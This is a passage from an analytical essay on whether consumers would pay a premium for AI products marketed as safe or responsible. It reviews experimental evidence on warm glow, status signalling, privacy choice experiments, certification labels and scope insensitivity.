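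Testing that idea would require comparing the automatic posts with a subtle display, such as a small badge that friends might happen to notice. None of the four groups read about such a display, and the anonymous donation doesn't count as one because it shows friends nothing.

Pooling also hid two effects that point in opposite directions. The paper gives enough detail to work them out separately, using the usual t-statistic for a difference between two groups:

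t = (M₁ − M₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here M is a group's average, s is its standard deviation (how widely the answers spread) and n is the number of people in it. By convention, a t above about 2 or below about −2 counts as statistically significant. For the posts group against the control group,

t = (3.893 − 3.369) / √(1.671²/84 + 1.536²/83) ≈ 2.1.

Posts alone raised extrinsic warm glow by about 0.52 points, but adding posts to the donation lowered it by about 0.34 points (t ≈ −1.4). The pooled difference of 0.09 is the average of these two effects.

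Neither effect is firmly established. If posts alone had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about 3.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.036). This p-value is not corrected for multiple tests, and it misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers used elsewhere in the paper. The effect of adding posts to the donation is even less certain and could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.8 to a rise of 0.1. A study would need about 360 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.34.

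The evidence that the two effects differ from each other is better (p = 0.014 in the researchers' own test). Posts apparently did more for people who had read nothing about a donation than for people who had.

The donation group scored 0.63 points higher than the posts group on extrinsic warm glow (t about 2.6), but this difference doesn't isolate the effect of a quiet signal versus an open one. The posts group read that the search engine would announce their support for a charity, with no mention of the charity receiving anything. The donation group read about a gift with no announcement, so the groups differed in both respects.

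Saravanos and colleagues offered two other explanations for the weak effect of posts. Participants may not have valued recognition on social media, or they may have disliked losing privacy. Another possible explanation is that people enjoy telling others about their good deeds but want to choose whom they tell.

A chatbot company would choose different designs depending on which explanation is right. If people object to losing privacy or control, an optional badge should work well, even a conspicuous one. But making the badge optional won't help much if people dislike anything that openly serves their vanity. Privacy may matter more for a chatbot than for most products, because a company that publishes facts about its users undermines its claim to be careful with their data.

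### From warm glow to wanting the product

A warm glow earns a company money only if it changes what people use or buy. In *Extending the Technology Acceptance Model 3 to Incorporate the Phenomenon of Warm-Glow*, Saravanos, Zervoudakis and Zheng (2022) asked 325 people in the United States whether they intended to use a similar imaginary search engine, with features meant to evoke both kinds of glow. The Technology Acceptance Model predicts people's intentions to use a technology from their beliefs about it, such as how useful it is and whether people who matter to them think they should use it.

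The model gives each belief a coefficient that measures how strongly it is associated with the intention to use the product, holding the other beliefs constant. Usefulness had the highest coefficient (0.296), followed by intrinsic warm glow (0.220), the views of important people (0.211) and extrinsic warm glow (0.190). With the two warm-glow scores added, the model explained 67.7% of the variation in intentions, up from 62.6%.

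Saravanos, Stott and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Warm-Glow on User Behavioral Intention to Adopt Technology*, did the same with 279 people and a newer model, known as UTAUT2. This time intrinsic warm glow had the largest coefficient, 0.359, ahead of enjoyment (0.329) and usefulness (0.302). Extrinsic warm glow had no detectable direct link with intention. But people who scored high on it also found the search engine more enjoyable and more useful, with coefficients of 0.501 and 0.509. Multiplying along these two paths gives

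0.501 × 0.329 + 0.509 × 0.302 ≈ 0.32,

and after some small negative terms Saravanos and colleagues reported a total effect of 0.278. The total for intrinsic warm glow was 0.491.

Whether warm glow or usefulness ranks first seems to depend on which questions stay in the analysis. In an earlier version of this study, *The Effect of Warm-Glow on User Perceived Usability and Intention to Adopt* (Saravanos, Zheng and Zervoudakis, 2022), which also had 279 participants, intrinsic warm glow had a direct coefficient of 0.258, behind usefulness at 0.310, and a total coefficient of 0.394. The researchers had dropped eight questions as redundant, including two of the three about intention, which they later restored.

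More basically, neither adoption study compares groups that read different descriptions, although the researchers call both studies experiments. The coefficients are associations between answers that the same person gave in one sitting, so anyone who generally liked the idea would score high on warm glow, usefulness and intention. The product was free, and nobody had a chance to use it.

However, a similar product already existed. Ecosia is a free search engine that devotes its profits to the environment, mainly by planting trees. When Saravanos and colleagues asked their 325 participants to name their favourite search engine, 83% chose Google, 11% DuckDuckGo, 4% Bing and about 2% any other. Many participants may never have heard of Ecosia, and some may have found its results worse, but their answers suggest that being free and supporting a good cause are not enough for a product to change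 people's habits.

### Does warm glow make a product seem better?

The links with enjoyment and usefulness suggest a halo effect, in which people who feel good about a product also think it works better. Saravanos (2025), in *How Warm-Glow Alters the Usability of Technology*, studied this by asking 164 people in the United States about another imaginary search engine. Participants with more intrinsic warm glow rated it as more effective, easier to use and more satisfying. Those with more extrinsic warm glow also rated it as more effective and satisfying, but not as easier to use.

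The strongest result was for intrinsic warm glow and satisfaction, with an F-statistic of 35.2, compared with 6.0 for effectiveness and 5.3 for ease of use. (A larger F means the pattern is harder to explain by chance.) The results for the two kinds of glow combined are unclear. Saravanos writes that having both made the search engine seem even easier to use, but in the tables the combined effect is significant for effectiveness (p = 0.007) and not for ease of use (p = 0.20).

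If AI products have a halo of this kind, it will be hard to tell why people pay for them. A buyer who chose the $24 subscription in the earlier example might sincerely say that its chatbot gives better answers, when the safety claim made the answers seem better. A survey would then record the extra $4 as payment for quality. The company would also earn the extra $4 even if the claim were false, because the halo depends only on what the buyer believes.

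### Green products in public and in private

Research on environmentally friendly goods has tested the effect of an audience more directly. In *Going Green to Be Seen*, Griskevicius, Tybur and Van den Bergh (2010) ran three experiments in which university students chose between greener products and more luxurious ones.

The first experiment had 168 students. Some read a story about starting work at a large company with a chance of promotion, which earlier tests had shown to arouse a desire for status. The others read about a lost concert ticket or read nothing. The green and luxury products cost the same, so students who chose green had to give up some luxury. The status story raised the share choosing the green car from 37.2% to 54.5%, and the green household cleaner from 25.7% to 41.8%. The share choosing the green dishwasher rose from 34.5% to 49.1%, just short of statistical significance.

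In the second experiment, 93 students imagined shopping either in a store or alone online. The status story made green products more attractive in the store. Online, it seemed to shift students toward luxury products instead, though the evidence for this is weak. Griskevicius and colleagues report a p-value of 0.058, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.09. Among students who hadn't read the status story, imagining the store rather than the website made no detectable difference. An audience therefore seems to matter mainly to people already thinking about status.

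In the last experiment, 156 students saw green products priced about 20% above or below the ordinary versions. A hybrid car, for example, might cost $30,000 and the standard model $24,000, or the reverse. Without the status story, students liked green products more when they were cheaper. The status story made green products more appealing only when they were more expensive. Griskevicius and colleagues explain this with costly signalling, the theory that a sacrifice impresses people because it shows that someone is both willing and able to make it. Buying a cheaper green product might suggest only that the buyer couldn't afford the ordinary version.

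All of these choices were hypothetical and the samples were small, but the results seem to show the opposite of the claim that people want their good deeds to be subtle. Students who were thinking about status liked being seen when they were in the store.

The two sets of findings can both be right, because a signal can be open in two ways. Other people in a shop can see what a customer puts in the basket without the customer announcing it, whereas an automatic social media post is an announcement. Many people may be happy for others to notice their good deeds but still hate to look as if they are boasting.

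### What drivers paid for a recognisable car

People who buy a Toyota Prius can be noticed without boasting, because the hybrid's unusual shape is recognisable at once. The Honda Civic Hybrid had almost the same environmental rating, but looked like any other Civic apart from a badge. In *Conspicuous Conservation*, Sexton and Sexton (2011) used this difference to estimate what drivers would pay to be seen as green.

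In their model, someone buys a Prius instead of a conventional car when

z(θ + θ̄) ≥ (Pₚ − P꜀) + (y꜀ − yₚ).

The right-hand side is the extra price of the Prius plus any comfort or performance the buyer gives up. On the left, z is how green the Prius is, θ is how much the buyer cares about the environment, and θ̄ is how much people in the community care on average. The θ part resembles intrinsic warm glow, and the θ̄ part resembles extrinsic warm glow. If nobody could tell that the car was green, θ̄ would drop out.

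The model predicts that every hybrid will sell better in greener places, because more people there have a high θ. But the Prius should gain more than the others, because only Prius owners get their neighbours' approval for driving a hybrid. Sexton and Sexton tested this with about 8 million vehicle registrations from Colorado and Washington State. They measured how green each zip code was by its support for the Democratic Party, and controlled for income, population density and the cars' environmental ratings.

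The Prius did gain more. They estimate that the wish to be seen as green accounted for 32.9% of its market share in Colorado and 10.1% in Washington. The estimated effect of support for the Democrats was negative for the Civic Hybrid and the Toyota Camry Hybrid, which suggests that some people in green areas passed over these cars for the more recognisable Prius.

The researchers converted market share into dollars by dividing it by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1.6, the Colorado figure is worth 32.9/1.6, or about 21% of the price ($4,200). With an elasticity of 4.8, it is worth only $1,400. The dollar amounts are rough because the elasticities came from older studies of other cars. *Conspicuous conservation*, the version published in 2014, puts the value of the signal between $430 and $4,200, depending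 on where the owner lives. A separate analysis, *The value of environmental status signaling*, puts it at $587, or 4.5% of the car's value.

This is the best evidence that visibility can raise a premium, because people spent real money. It isn't conclusive, since neighbours can also copy a recognisable car more easily, which would produce some of the same pattern. The result is also difficult to apply to AI for several reasons.

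Other people can see which car someone drives, but most people use a chatbot alone. Suppose a chatbot marketed as safe costs an extra $4 a month. A buyer's own concern about AI safety makes it worth $3 a month to them, and their friends' approval would add $2. The extra $4 is then worth paying only if their friends can see which chatbot they use. The friends' approval also depends on whether they care about AI safety. Similarly, the estimated value of the Prius signal in Colorado was more than twice the state average in Denver, but about 18% below it in Loveland.

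The model also assumes that everyone knows how green each car is, which is reasonable because cars have official fuel-economy ratings. For a credence good such as AI safety, z can only be what the buyer and their friends believe about the company. Visibility then rewards the company for its reputation, regardless of how much safety work it does.

Even when a company is honest, customers who pay to be seen may fund the wrong things. Sexton and Sexton worry that people spend too much on solar panels and too little on insulation, which nobody notices. They mention homeowners who put panels on the shaded side of the house so that people can see them from the street. An AI company with such customers has a reason to prefer safety work that makes a good announcement to equally valuable work that customers don't see, such as protecting its models from theft.

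### Rewards and intentions

An audience also judges why somebody did a good deed. *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, a 2009 paper by the economists Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier, describes an experiment in which people earned money for a charity by repeatedly pressing keys on a keyboard. Some worked in private and others knew they would have to tell the group how they had done, and some also earned money for themselves. The researchers found that the wish to look good was an important motive, and that paying people was less effective in public than in private. A likely reason is that onlookers can't tell whether a paid helper is being generous or just wants the money.

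A discount on a responsible chatbot should likewise attract people who use it privately, but it might do little for those who want others to admire their choice. Free chatbots offer even less to show off, because picking one free product over another usually involves little sacrifice. Giving up a familiar chatbot and years of saved conversations is a sacrifice, but friends may not know about it.

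In *When Going Green Backfires* (2014), George Newman, Margarita Gorlin and Ravi Dhar found that people were less likely to buy a green product if the company had intended the environmental benefit than if the same benefit was a side effect. People assumed that a company that intended the benefit had taken resources away from the product's quality.

This is the opposite of the halo in the search-engine studies. The difference may come from what participants knew about quality. In the four-group experiment, Saravanos and colleagues told people that the new search engine worked exactly like Google, so they had little reason to suspect a trade-off. Chatbot users have reason to suspect one, because safeguards can make a model less helpful. A developer that advertises its safety work may need to show that its product is just as capable, or some customers will assume that it isn't.

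The cheaper response for a company would be to say less about safety, or to present it as a by-product of good engineering. That could protect sales, but it would make the premium less useful. If safety really is a by-product, the company would have provided it anyway, so the extra money buys no additional safety. Otherwise, the company has to play down work it should be documenting for outside checkers.

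### Where visibility would help an AI company

These findings suggest that visibility would raise the safety premium most for AI products that other people see in passing, such as a meeting note-taker whose name appears on everyone's screen. The effect should be stronger among colleagues who care about AI safety, believe the company's claims and know that the product costs more. For a chatbot that people ask about their health or marriage, visibility could easily lower the premium, especially if the company controlled the display. An optional badge seems the safest choice for most products, since customers who don't want it can ignore it.

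These conclusions are inferences from studies of cars, household goods and hypothetical search engines. A fairly simple experiment could test them directly. Researchers could offer people a real choice between a $20 chatbot subscription and a $24 one with a safety claim, and randomly vary how the $24 product displays the customer's choice: not at all, with a small automatic badge, with an optional badge, or with an automatic post. Comparing the small automatic badge with the post would test whether people prefer subtlety. Comparing it with the optional badge would show how much they value control. If the researchers also varied whether an independent body had checked the claim, they could learn whether people who want their choice to be seen care about that check.

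### A quiet claim can still be false

Modest companies often seem more trustworthy than boastful ones. But a careless company can adopt a modest tone as easily as a careful one can, so tone is no better than a badge for telling them apart.

In the search-engine experiment, participants reported the most warm glow after reading a single sentence about an anonymous donation, with no receipt or audit to support it. No charity received anything, but this wasn't a deception because participants were only imagining the search engine. A real company could use the same sentence, and its users would find an anonymous donation harder to check than a public one.

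Quiet claims may make dishonesty more profitable because they are harder to check. A journalist can investigate a company's claim that outside experts test every model before release, but not its description of a chatbot as "thoughtfully made." A company that makes only the vaguer claim therefore likely has a lower p, the yearly chance of exposure, which makes the earlier honesty condition, pD > F, harder to meet.

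In the earlier invented example, where exposure cost the company $720 million, a false label was more profitable than honest work at a 10% chance of exposure and less profitable at 30%. Suppose a specific claim has a 30% chance of exposure, a vague one has a 10% chance, and customers pay the same premium for both. The company would then do the work only if it made the specific claim. Loud slogans can be just as vague, so the company's incentive to do the work depends on whether anyone can check the claim.

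Customers who like to be seen might also change D, the cost of exposure. Once a newspaper has exposed a false safety claim, using the product in front of friends who read the story becomes embarrassing, which gives these customers a strong reason to leave that people who enjoy a private glow don't have. Until the story appears, customers who like to be seen have little reason to check the claim themselves, because they need only their friends to believe it. Buyers in these experiments never learned after choosing that a claim was false, so how many of either kind would leave is unknown.

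## Surveys and choice experiments: what people say they would pay for responsible AI

The search-engine experiments measured warm glow but not what people would pay for it. Other researchers have estimated what people would pay for features of AI products, mostly with choice experiments, which are surveys where people choose between products whose features and prices vary at random. Nearly all the features in these studies protect the buyer personally, and most participants weren't spending real money, so the results, though given in dollars a month, aren't direct estimates of a safety premium.

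### From choices to dollars

Choice experiments assume that people pick the option they value most. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which applied the method to ethical principles for AI, argues that it is more reliable than other ways of asking about preferences because it makes people weigh features against one another, as they do when they shop. Without such trade-offs, almost anyone will say yes to more privacy.

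*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) is the most detailed recent example. Zou works for Profound, a company that helps brands track how AI assistants talk about them. In June 2026, 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants each chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, and could also pick neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company used those conversations to train its model, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

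The analysis gives each plan a utility, which measures how much a person likes it:

U = b₁·Review + b₂·Training + b₃·Ads + b₄·Price + ε

Review is 1 if humans read the conversations and 0 if they don't. Training and Ads work the same way, and Price is in dollars a month. The coefficients b₁ to b₄ measure how much each item changes the plan's appeal, and ε stands for everything else that affects the choice. If V is the utility without ε, the probability of choosing plan A over plan B is

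exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)).

The researcher finds the coefficients that best fit the choices people made. A coefficient means little by itself, but the ratio of two coefficients has a natural meaning. Suppose two plans are identical except that one has human review and the other costs w dollars more. They are equally attractive when b₁ = b₄·w, so

w = b₁ / b₄.

The willingness to pay to avoid human review is b₁ divided by b₄. Zou's results imply that b₁ is about −0.46 and b₄ about −0.041, which gives $11.20 a month. With those coefficients, about 61% of people would choose the plan without human review if both plans cost the same, and 50% would still choose it if it cost $11.20 more. So a company that added $11.20 to its price couldn't expect every customer to pay it.

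### What users said privacy was worth

| Feature | Average value a month | For tasks that aren't sensitive | For highly sensitive tasks | Choices where it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | Little difference | Little difference | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 | 16% |

Price was the main reason for another 38% of choices. Users who worried most about their data would pay more than $15 to avoid human review and nearly $7 to avoid training. Zou points out that public debate focuses on training, although users minded it the least of the three.

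The dollar amounts seem high. Together the three features come to $20.63 a month, more than the $20 subscription in the earlier examples. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median user would have given up every AI tool for a month in exchange for about $11. The two surveys used different methods, and a median can be much lower than an average. Still, the $11 was compensation for a loss, and such amounts tend to be high, so it is odd that keeping human readers out is worth as much as the whole product.

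Past behaviour is also a reason to treat the dollar figures with caution. More than 80% of the users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. This is an imperfect test, because roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and people can't easily shop for a protection they don't know they lack. Some of the 18% may also have wanted the plan for its other features.

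### How hypothetical bias changes the figures

Hypothetical bias is people's tendency to state a higher willingness to pay in a survey than they show with real money. It can enter a choice experiment through b₄, the price coefficient in the formula for w. Respondents aren't spending real money, so they give price less weight and b₄ moves closer to zero. Since every dollar value has b₄ in the denominator, they all rise by the same proportion. If real customers were twice as sensitive to price as Zou's respondents, the three values would fall to $5.60, $3.23 and $1.49.

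Zou calls the figures relative valuations for this reason. A mistake in b₄ could change the amounts but not the order of the three features. The estimates also leave out every case where someone chose neither plan. If people often did that because both plans cost too much, the omission would make users look less sensitive to price than they are.

Researchers disagree about how large the bias usually is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), a paper on training AI with human feedback, relies on unpaid answers and cites a 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues to support the view that paid and unpaid answers are broadly similar. In that review, the median study found hypothetical values 1.35 times as high as real ones, but some studies found far larger gaps. Dividing by 1.35 would reduce the $11.20 to about $8.30. By contrast, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites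 field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for better privacy.

People probably overstate what they would pay by more when a feature benefits others. Survey respondents may get a warm glow from saying they would pay for the responsible product, without spending anything. Saying they would pay to keep strangers from reading their messages has less of that appeal, because the feature protects them.

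Researchers can reduce the problem by making a purchase possible. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models. The researchers then picked one model at random. Anyone who had bid at least what that model cost to provide would get access at that cost, and nobody else would pay anything. The bid doesn't affect the price, so people do best by stating their true maximum. The same procedure would work for a subscription with a safety claim.

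### Who benefits from the features people value

All three of Zou's features protect the person who buys them. The most popular one, a promise that no human will ever read a chat, might even conflict with public safety. If a developer has staff read suspicious conversations to catch people planning attacks, the promise removes that safeguard. A company that made this promise to earn the $11.20 could give its users more privacy while becoming more dangerous to the public.

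In an older German study, *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022), König, Wurster and Siewert ran a choice experiment on personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 people. Respondents valued assistants that could explain their decisions, though a minor cost was enough to cancel out this advantage. They hardly cared about energy efficiency, a feature that mainly helps others.

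The result for energy efficiency suggests that warm glow won't pay for public benefits. People were willing to pay almost nothing for the feature, even though surveys tend to exaggerate what they would pay for a good cause. But in 2022 people may not have thought of an AI assistant as a large user of energy, and someone indifferent to its electricity use might still care whether it could help build a weapon.

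Checking by outsiders did better in a study of 3,268 consumers that Harvard Business Review published in 2025. According to a summary by the department-store association IADS, *How responsible AI protects the bottom line* (2025), privacy had an average importance of 31% and auditability 26%, the two highest of five features. These scores measure how much each feature influenced choices relative to the other four, not how much money people would pay, and they would change if the study had used a different list of features.

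The summary gives two figures for the increase in adoption from responsible features: "up to 63%" and, for certain applications, a rise from 2.4% to 63.19%. These can't be the same result, since a 63% increase on 2.4% gives 3.9%. The second would be a 26-fold increase, and a company probably wouldn't try to sell a product that only 2.4% of people would accept. Neither figure measures how much more people would pay.

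| Feature | Study | Who mainly benefits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review, sponsored answers or training | Zou | The user | $11.20, $6.46 and $2.97 a month |
| Privacy | IADS | The user | 31% importance |
| Auditability | IADS | The user, and possibly others | 26% importance |
| Explanations of decisions | König and colleagues | Mostly the user | Valued, but minor costs cancel it out |
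| Energy efficiency | König and colleagues | Everyone | Hardly valued |

None of these experiments measured what people would pay for safety testing or a lower risk of catastrophe. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a plan for a larger experiment that would give about 5,000 US adults ten choices each, some including an assistant from a public institution. The registry entry, last updated in January 2026, lists the trial as in development and gives no results. The features it lists are the type of provider, performance, access conditions and the monthly fee, so the experiment may show whether people would pay more for a provider that isn't a private company, but not what they would pay for safety work.

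### Why these prices don't measure warm glow

Zou's respondents would pay more to avoid human review when the task was sensitive, which is consistent with protecting their own privacy. Warm glow from supporting a responsible company shouldn't depend much on whether the user is asking about a recipe or a medical symptom. But some of the $9.45 that people would pay to avoid review even when the task isn't sensitive could reflect warm glow, or a belief that snooping is wrong whatever it reveals. The experiment can't separate these motives.

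To measure warm glow, a choice experiment would have to vary the buyer's contribution to safety while holding the buyer's own protection constant. The design could follow Andreoni's utility function, U(x, G, g). Imagine two chatbots with the same abilities and privacy, where one costs an extra $4 that goes into a safety budget. In one version of the experiment, the company adds the $4 to what it already spends, so both the buyer's contribution g and the total G rise. In the other, the company withdraws $4 of its own money for every $4 a buyer contributes, so only g rises. If buyers understand the arrangement, any premium they pay in the second version is warm glow. The additional amount they pay in the first version shows how much they care about increasing G.

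Choice experiments also usually ask people to assume each product's description is true, so the $11.20 is the value of a plan that really has no human review. Someone who thinks the company has only a 50% chance of keeping its promise should offer about half, or $5.60. Evidence that raised this person's confidence to 90% would be worth another $4.48 a month, so there may be a market for assurance about privacy, though not necessarily about public safety.

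### Trust and the decision to pay

A developer can also earn a safety premium by winning more customers at the same price. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that trust works this way in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They asked 289 US adults about AI agents that could take over everyday tasks, such as booking travel or managing money. Each participant rated nine tasks and typed in what they would pay to have an AI do each one.

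The median answer was $10 for a single use and $5 for a monthly subscription, and about 30% of the answers were zero. One answer put the value of a single use at $200,000, which shows why researchers often prefer choice experiments to open questions about money. To handle such extremes, Wheeler and colleagues first analyzed whether people would pay anything, and then the logarithm of the amount among those who would.

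Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with 52% higher odds of being willing to pay for a monthly subscription. In a group where 70% would pay, that is equivalent to an increase to about 78%. Among people willing to pay, trust had no clear link with the amount they offered. People who expected the AI to save them money were more likely to pay, and they offered about 15% more for each extra point on the scale measuring that expectation.

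If the pattern holds for chatbots, a trusted developer might sell more $20 subscriptions without being able to charge $24. The extra sales can still satisfy the theory's funding condition. But participants rated their trust in the AI to complete a task, which is closer to reliability than to responsibility, and the study didn't vary trust experimentally.

It also suggests a gap in Zou's estimates. Mental health was among the areas where people worried most about privacy, and it had the highest share of answers that valued a single use at zero (43.9%). Some people may prefer to avoid AI for sensitive matters rather than pay for a more private version. In Zou's experiment, such people could decline both plans, and the dollar values would then exclude their choices.

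Consultancies often present the link between trust and business success more confidently. Deloitte, for example, uses a consumer survey to argue that technology companies with responsible practices are likely to earn trust and "drive deeper engagement". Such a survey can show that trust and engagement go together, but people who enjoy technology may both trust and use it more. Using a product can also create trust. Zou raises the same problem about users' trust in chatbot companies and suggests following people over time to see which comes first.

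### Do labels make people want an AI system?

Experiments on certification labels give better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers decide who sees a label. Most measure trust or intentions instead of willingness to pay.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate their willingness to use AI systems from 0 to 100, then told them the systems had earned a label and asked again. For important decisions, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, the average rating rose from 52.9 to 61.3. For everyday uses, such as music recommendations, it rose by 4.6 points. Everyone saw the label between the two ratings, so some may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers expected.

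de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. In two studies of an imaginary hiring system, with participants recruited through social media and direct messages, the label raised the intention to use it by between 1.1 and 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. In a representative UK sample of 846 people, the effect was only 0.55 points. It was about the same for important and trivial uses. The participants without a label in that study read that the system had not received one, which may have sounded like a warning and made the label look more effective.

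In one of their comparisons, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI produced more trust than a plain version of the same label. Printing the requirements costs almost nothing, so a company could get this benefit from a cheap label, which should worry anyone who wants labels to reward safety work. Labels can also hurt honest competitors. De Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a labelled system lowered people's trust in an unlabelled one, even though its developer may simply not have applied for a label.

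Other studies found little effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which seals generally didn't increase trust in AI, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), 520 people imagined handing part of an inheritance to an adviser. One group read that an agency had certified their AI adviser. Another read that it had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended for every possible input. A third group was told nothing about their AI adviser's quality, and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

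The type of assurance made almost no difference to trust. The median sum entrusted to the verified adviser was higher, but the researchers report this only as a descriptive difference. News that the investment had succeeded or failed changed trust much more. That is sensible when a product's quality shows in its results, although one investment is weak evidence about an adviser.

Labels may help only until people trust the system enough, an idea Tausch and colleagues discuss that could reconcile the conflicting results. This would fit the larger gains for important decisions in the Swiss survey, where trust started lower, but not the UK result, where the stakes made no difference. In the earlier model, m(s) may rise when a developer first offers some assurance and then flatten, so that much stronger evidence earns the developer no more than an ordinary certificate.

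### Bidding real money for a label

Erlei and colleagues used small amounts of real money to measure what a label was worth to people. Their 610 participants first chose between a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth $1) and a basket worth 35 coins that an AI had personalised with their data. Using the AI carried a risk that the data would leak to a seller, who would then charge them 30 coins more for another product.

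People were less willing to use the AI when they didn't know the size of the risk. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the AI, the same as in a neutral version where a random surcharge replaced the leak. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 42% used the AI if it relied on data about their preferences and 34% if it relied on their age, gender and income, compared with 56% in the neutral version. A company that can credibly tell its users how likely a leak is may therefore gain customers.

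Participants then bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins in money terms, because anyone could avoid the risk by taking the standard basket, which paid 15 coins less. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, or about 35 cents, and the others bid 13.6.

Erlei and colleagues see this as strong demand for transparency. But bids could range from 0 to 30 coins, and participants who were unsure what to do might have picked a number near the middle. Bids were also much the same in the neutral version, so the privacy threat seems to have added little. The best evidence that participants cared about privacy came afterwards, when they learned what had happened to their data and could change their bids. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about three or four coins, while those who had only drawn the surcharge did not.

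The label in this experiment protected only the buyer and was perfectly accurate, whereas real certified products can disappoint. According to OwnYourAI's summary of *Certified But Imperfect*, a 2026 experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, an unreliable AI system violated people's expectations more when it was certified, which led to a sharper fall in trust. A label might therefore increase D, a company's loss from being found out, but only for failures that users can see for themselves.

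## Experiments in older ethical markets: does the premium grow with the good done?

Most studies of AI products test only whether a feature, such as a label, is present or absent. To learn whether customers would reward a developer for doing more safety work, researchers would have to vary the amount of work, and no known study has done so for AI. Economists have run such tests for wildlife, carbon emissions and road safety. They often find scope insensitivity, where people pay about the same for a large benefit as for a small one. In a 1992 American survey, people offered roughly the same sum to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

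### Buying moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, reported a telephone survey of residents of the Vancouver area. One group said what they would pay for a long list of environmental services, including wilderness protection, clean air and preparation for disasters. A second group was asked only about preparation for disasters, and a third only about extra equipment and staff for rescues, which is one part of that preparation. The average amounts were $136, $152 and $123, and the medians did not differ significantly, although the first group's list included everything the other two groups were asked about and much more.

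The researchers then asked the first group to divide its $136. People assigned only $14 to rescue equipment and staff, which the third group had valued at $123. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that the answers reflected what people would pay for moral satisfaction, which they identified with warm glow, and a small good cause can supply about as much of that as a large one.

Critics, including the economist V. Kerry Smith, replied that the survey was poorly specified. Someone who hears only that rescue services will improve can imagine almost any amount of improvement. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, points out that many later surveys found higher values for larger goods. Those that didn't may have had too few participants, or used telephone interviews, which discourage careful thought. People also sometimes prefer a smaller increase to a larger one.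 In northern Wisconsin, people would pay more to raise the wolf population to 300 than to 800, partly because they feared for their pets and livestock.

People also value private goods inconsistently. Bishop cites an experiment with real money in which the price people put on part of a restaurant meal depended on whether they valued it alone or within a larger bundle. Warm glow presumably doesn't explain this difference, since the meal was for their own enjoyment.

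In *Determinants of Insensitivity to Quantity in Valuation of Public Goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) report 11 experiments whose results were generally inconsistent with warm glow as the cause of this insensitivity. They favoured a simpler explanation, that people respond to how important the type of good seems and neglect the quantity.

A flat premium therefore doesn't prove that buyers want a warm glow. The cause makes little difference to an AI developer's incentives, because extra safety work earns nothing extra either way. It matters more for the remedy, since showing quantities more clearly might help buyers who overlook them but not buyers who only want to have done something good.

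### Investors who paid for real carbon savings

In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) avoided many of the weaknesses of the early surveys. They offered members of a Dutch investors' association a choice between two funds with the same past returns and risk, one of which also saved carbon dioxide. A €1,000 investment in that fund saved 0.5 tonnes for half of the investors and 5 tonnes for the other half.

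The researchers adjusted the funds' fees over seven choices to find how much more each investor would pay for the green fund. They then made a real €1,000 investment for ten randomly selected participants, deducted a fee, and paid for the carbon savings through verified projects. This procedure gave each investor an incentive to answer truthfully.

When the fees were equal, 93% chose the green fund, and on average investors would pay €45.67 extra for it. But those who could save ten times as much carbon would pay only €6.29 more than the others, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.363). Heeb and colleagues repeated the experiment with other investors and other comparisons:

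| Investors and choice | Smaller benefit | Ten times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors, one green fund | €42.49 (0.5 tonnes) | €48.78 (5 tonnes) |
| Dedicated impact investors, one green fund | €48.38 (0.5 tonnes) | €49.64 (5 tonnes) |
| Private investors, two green funds side by side | €31.09 (0.5 tonnes) | €40.07 (5 tonnes) |
| Private investors, two weaker funds side by side | €28.01 (0.05 tonnes) | €36.89 (0.5 tonnes) |
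| Private investors, higher past return instead of carbon | €12.82 (0.5 points a year) | €121.22 (5 points a year) |

The last row shows that the method could detect sensitivity. Investors would pay 9.5 times as much for ten times the extra return.

Participants had also understood the carbon figures. The researchers translated the savings into trees planted and kilometres of air travel, and afterwards 95% of participants could state the exact amount. Those with the 5-tonne fund rated its contribution to fighting climate change more highly. On average, investors guessed that saving a tonne of carbon dioxide costs about €99, which puts 0.5 tonnes at about €49 and 5 tonnes at about €493. The 0.5-tonne group therefore offered close to the estimated cost of its savings, while the 5-tonne group offered about a tenth.

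The 118 experienced impact investors were just as insensitive to the amount of good done, even though, to do good with their money, they had taken courses, joined networks or instructed their advisers.

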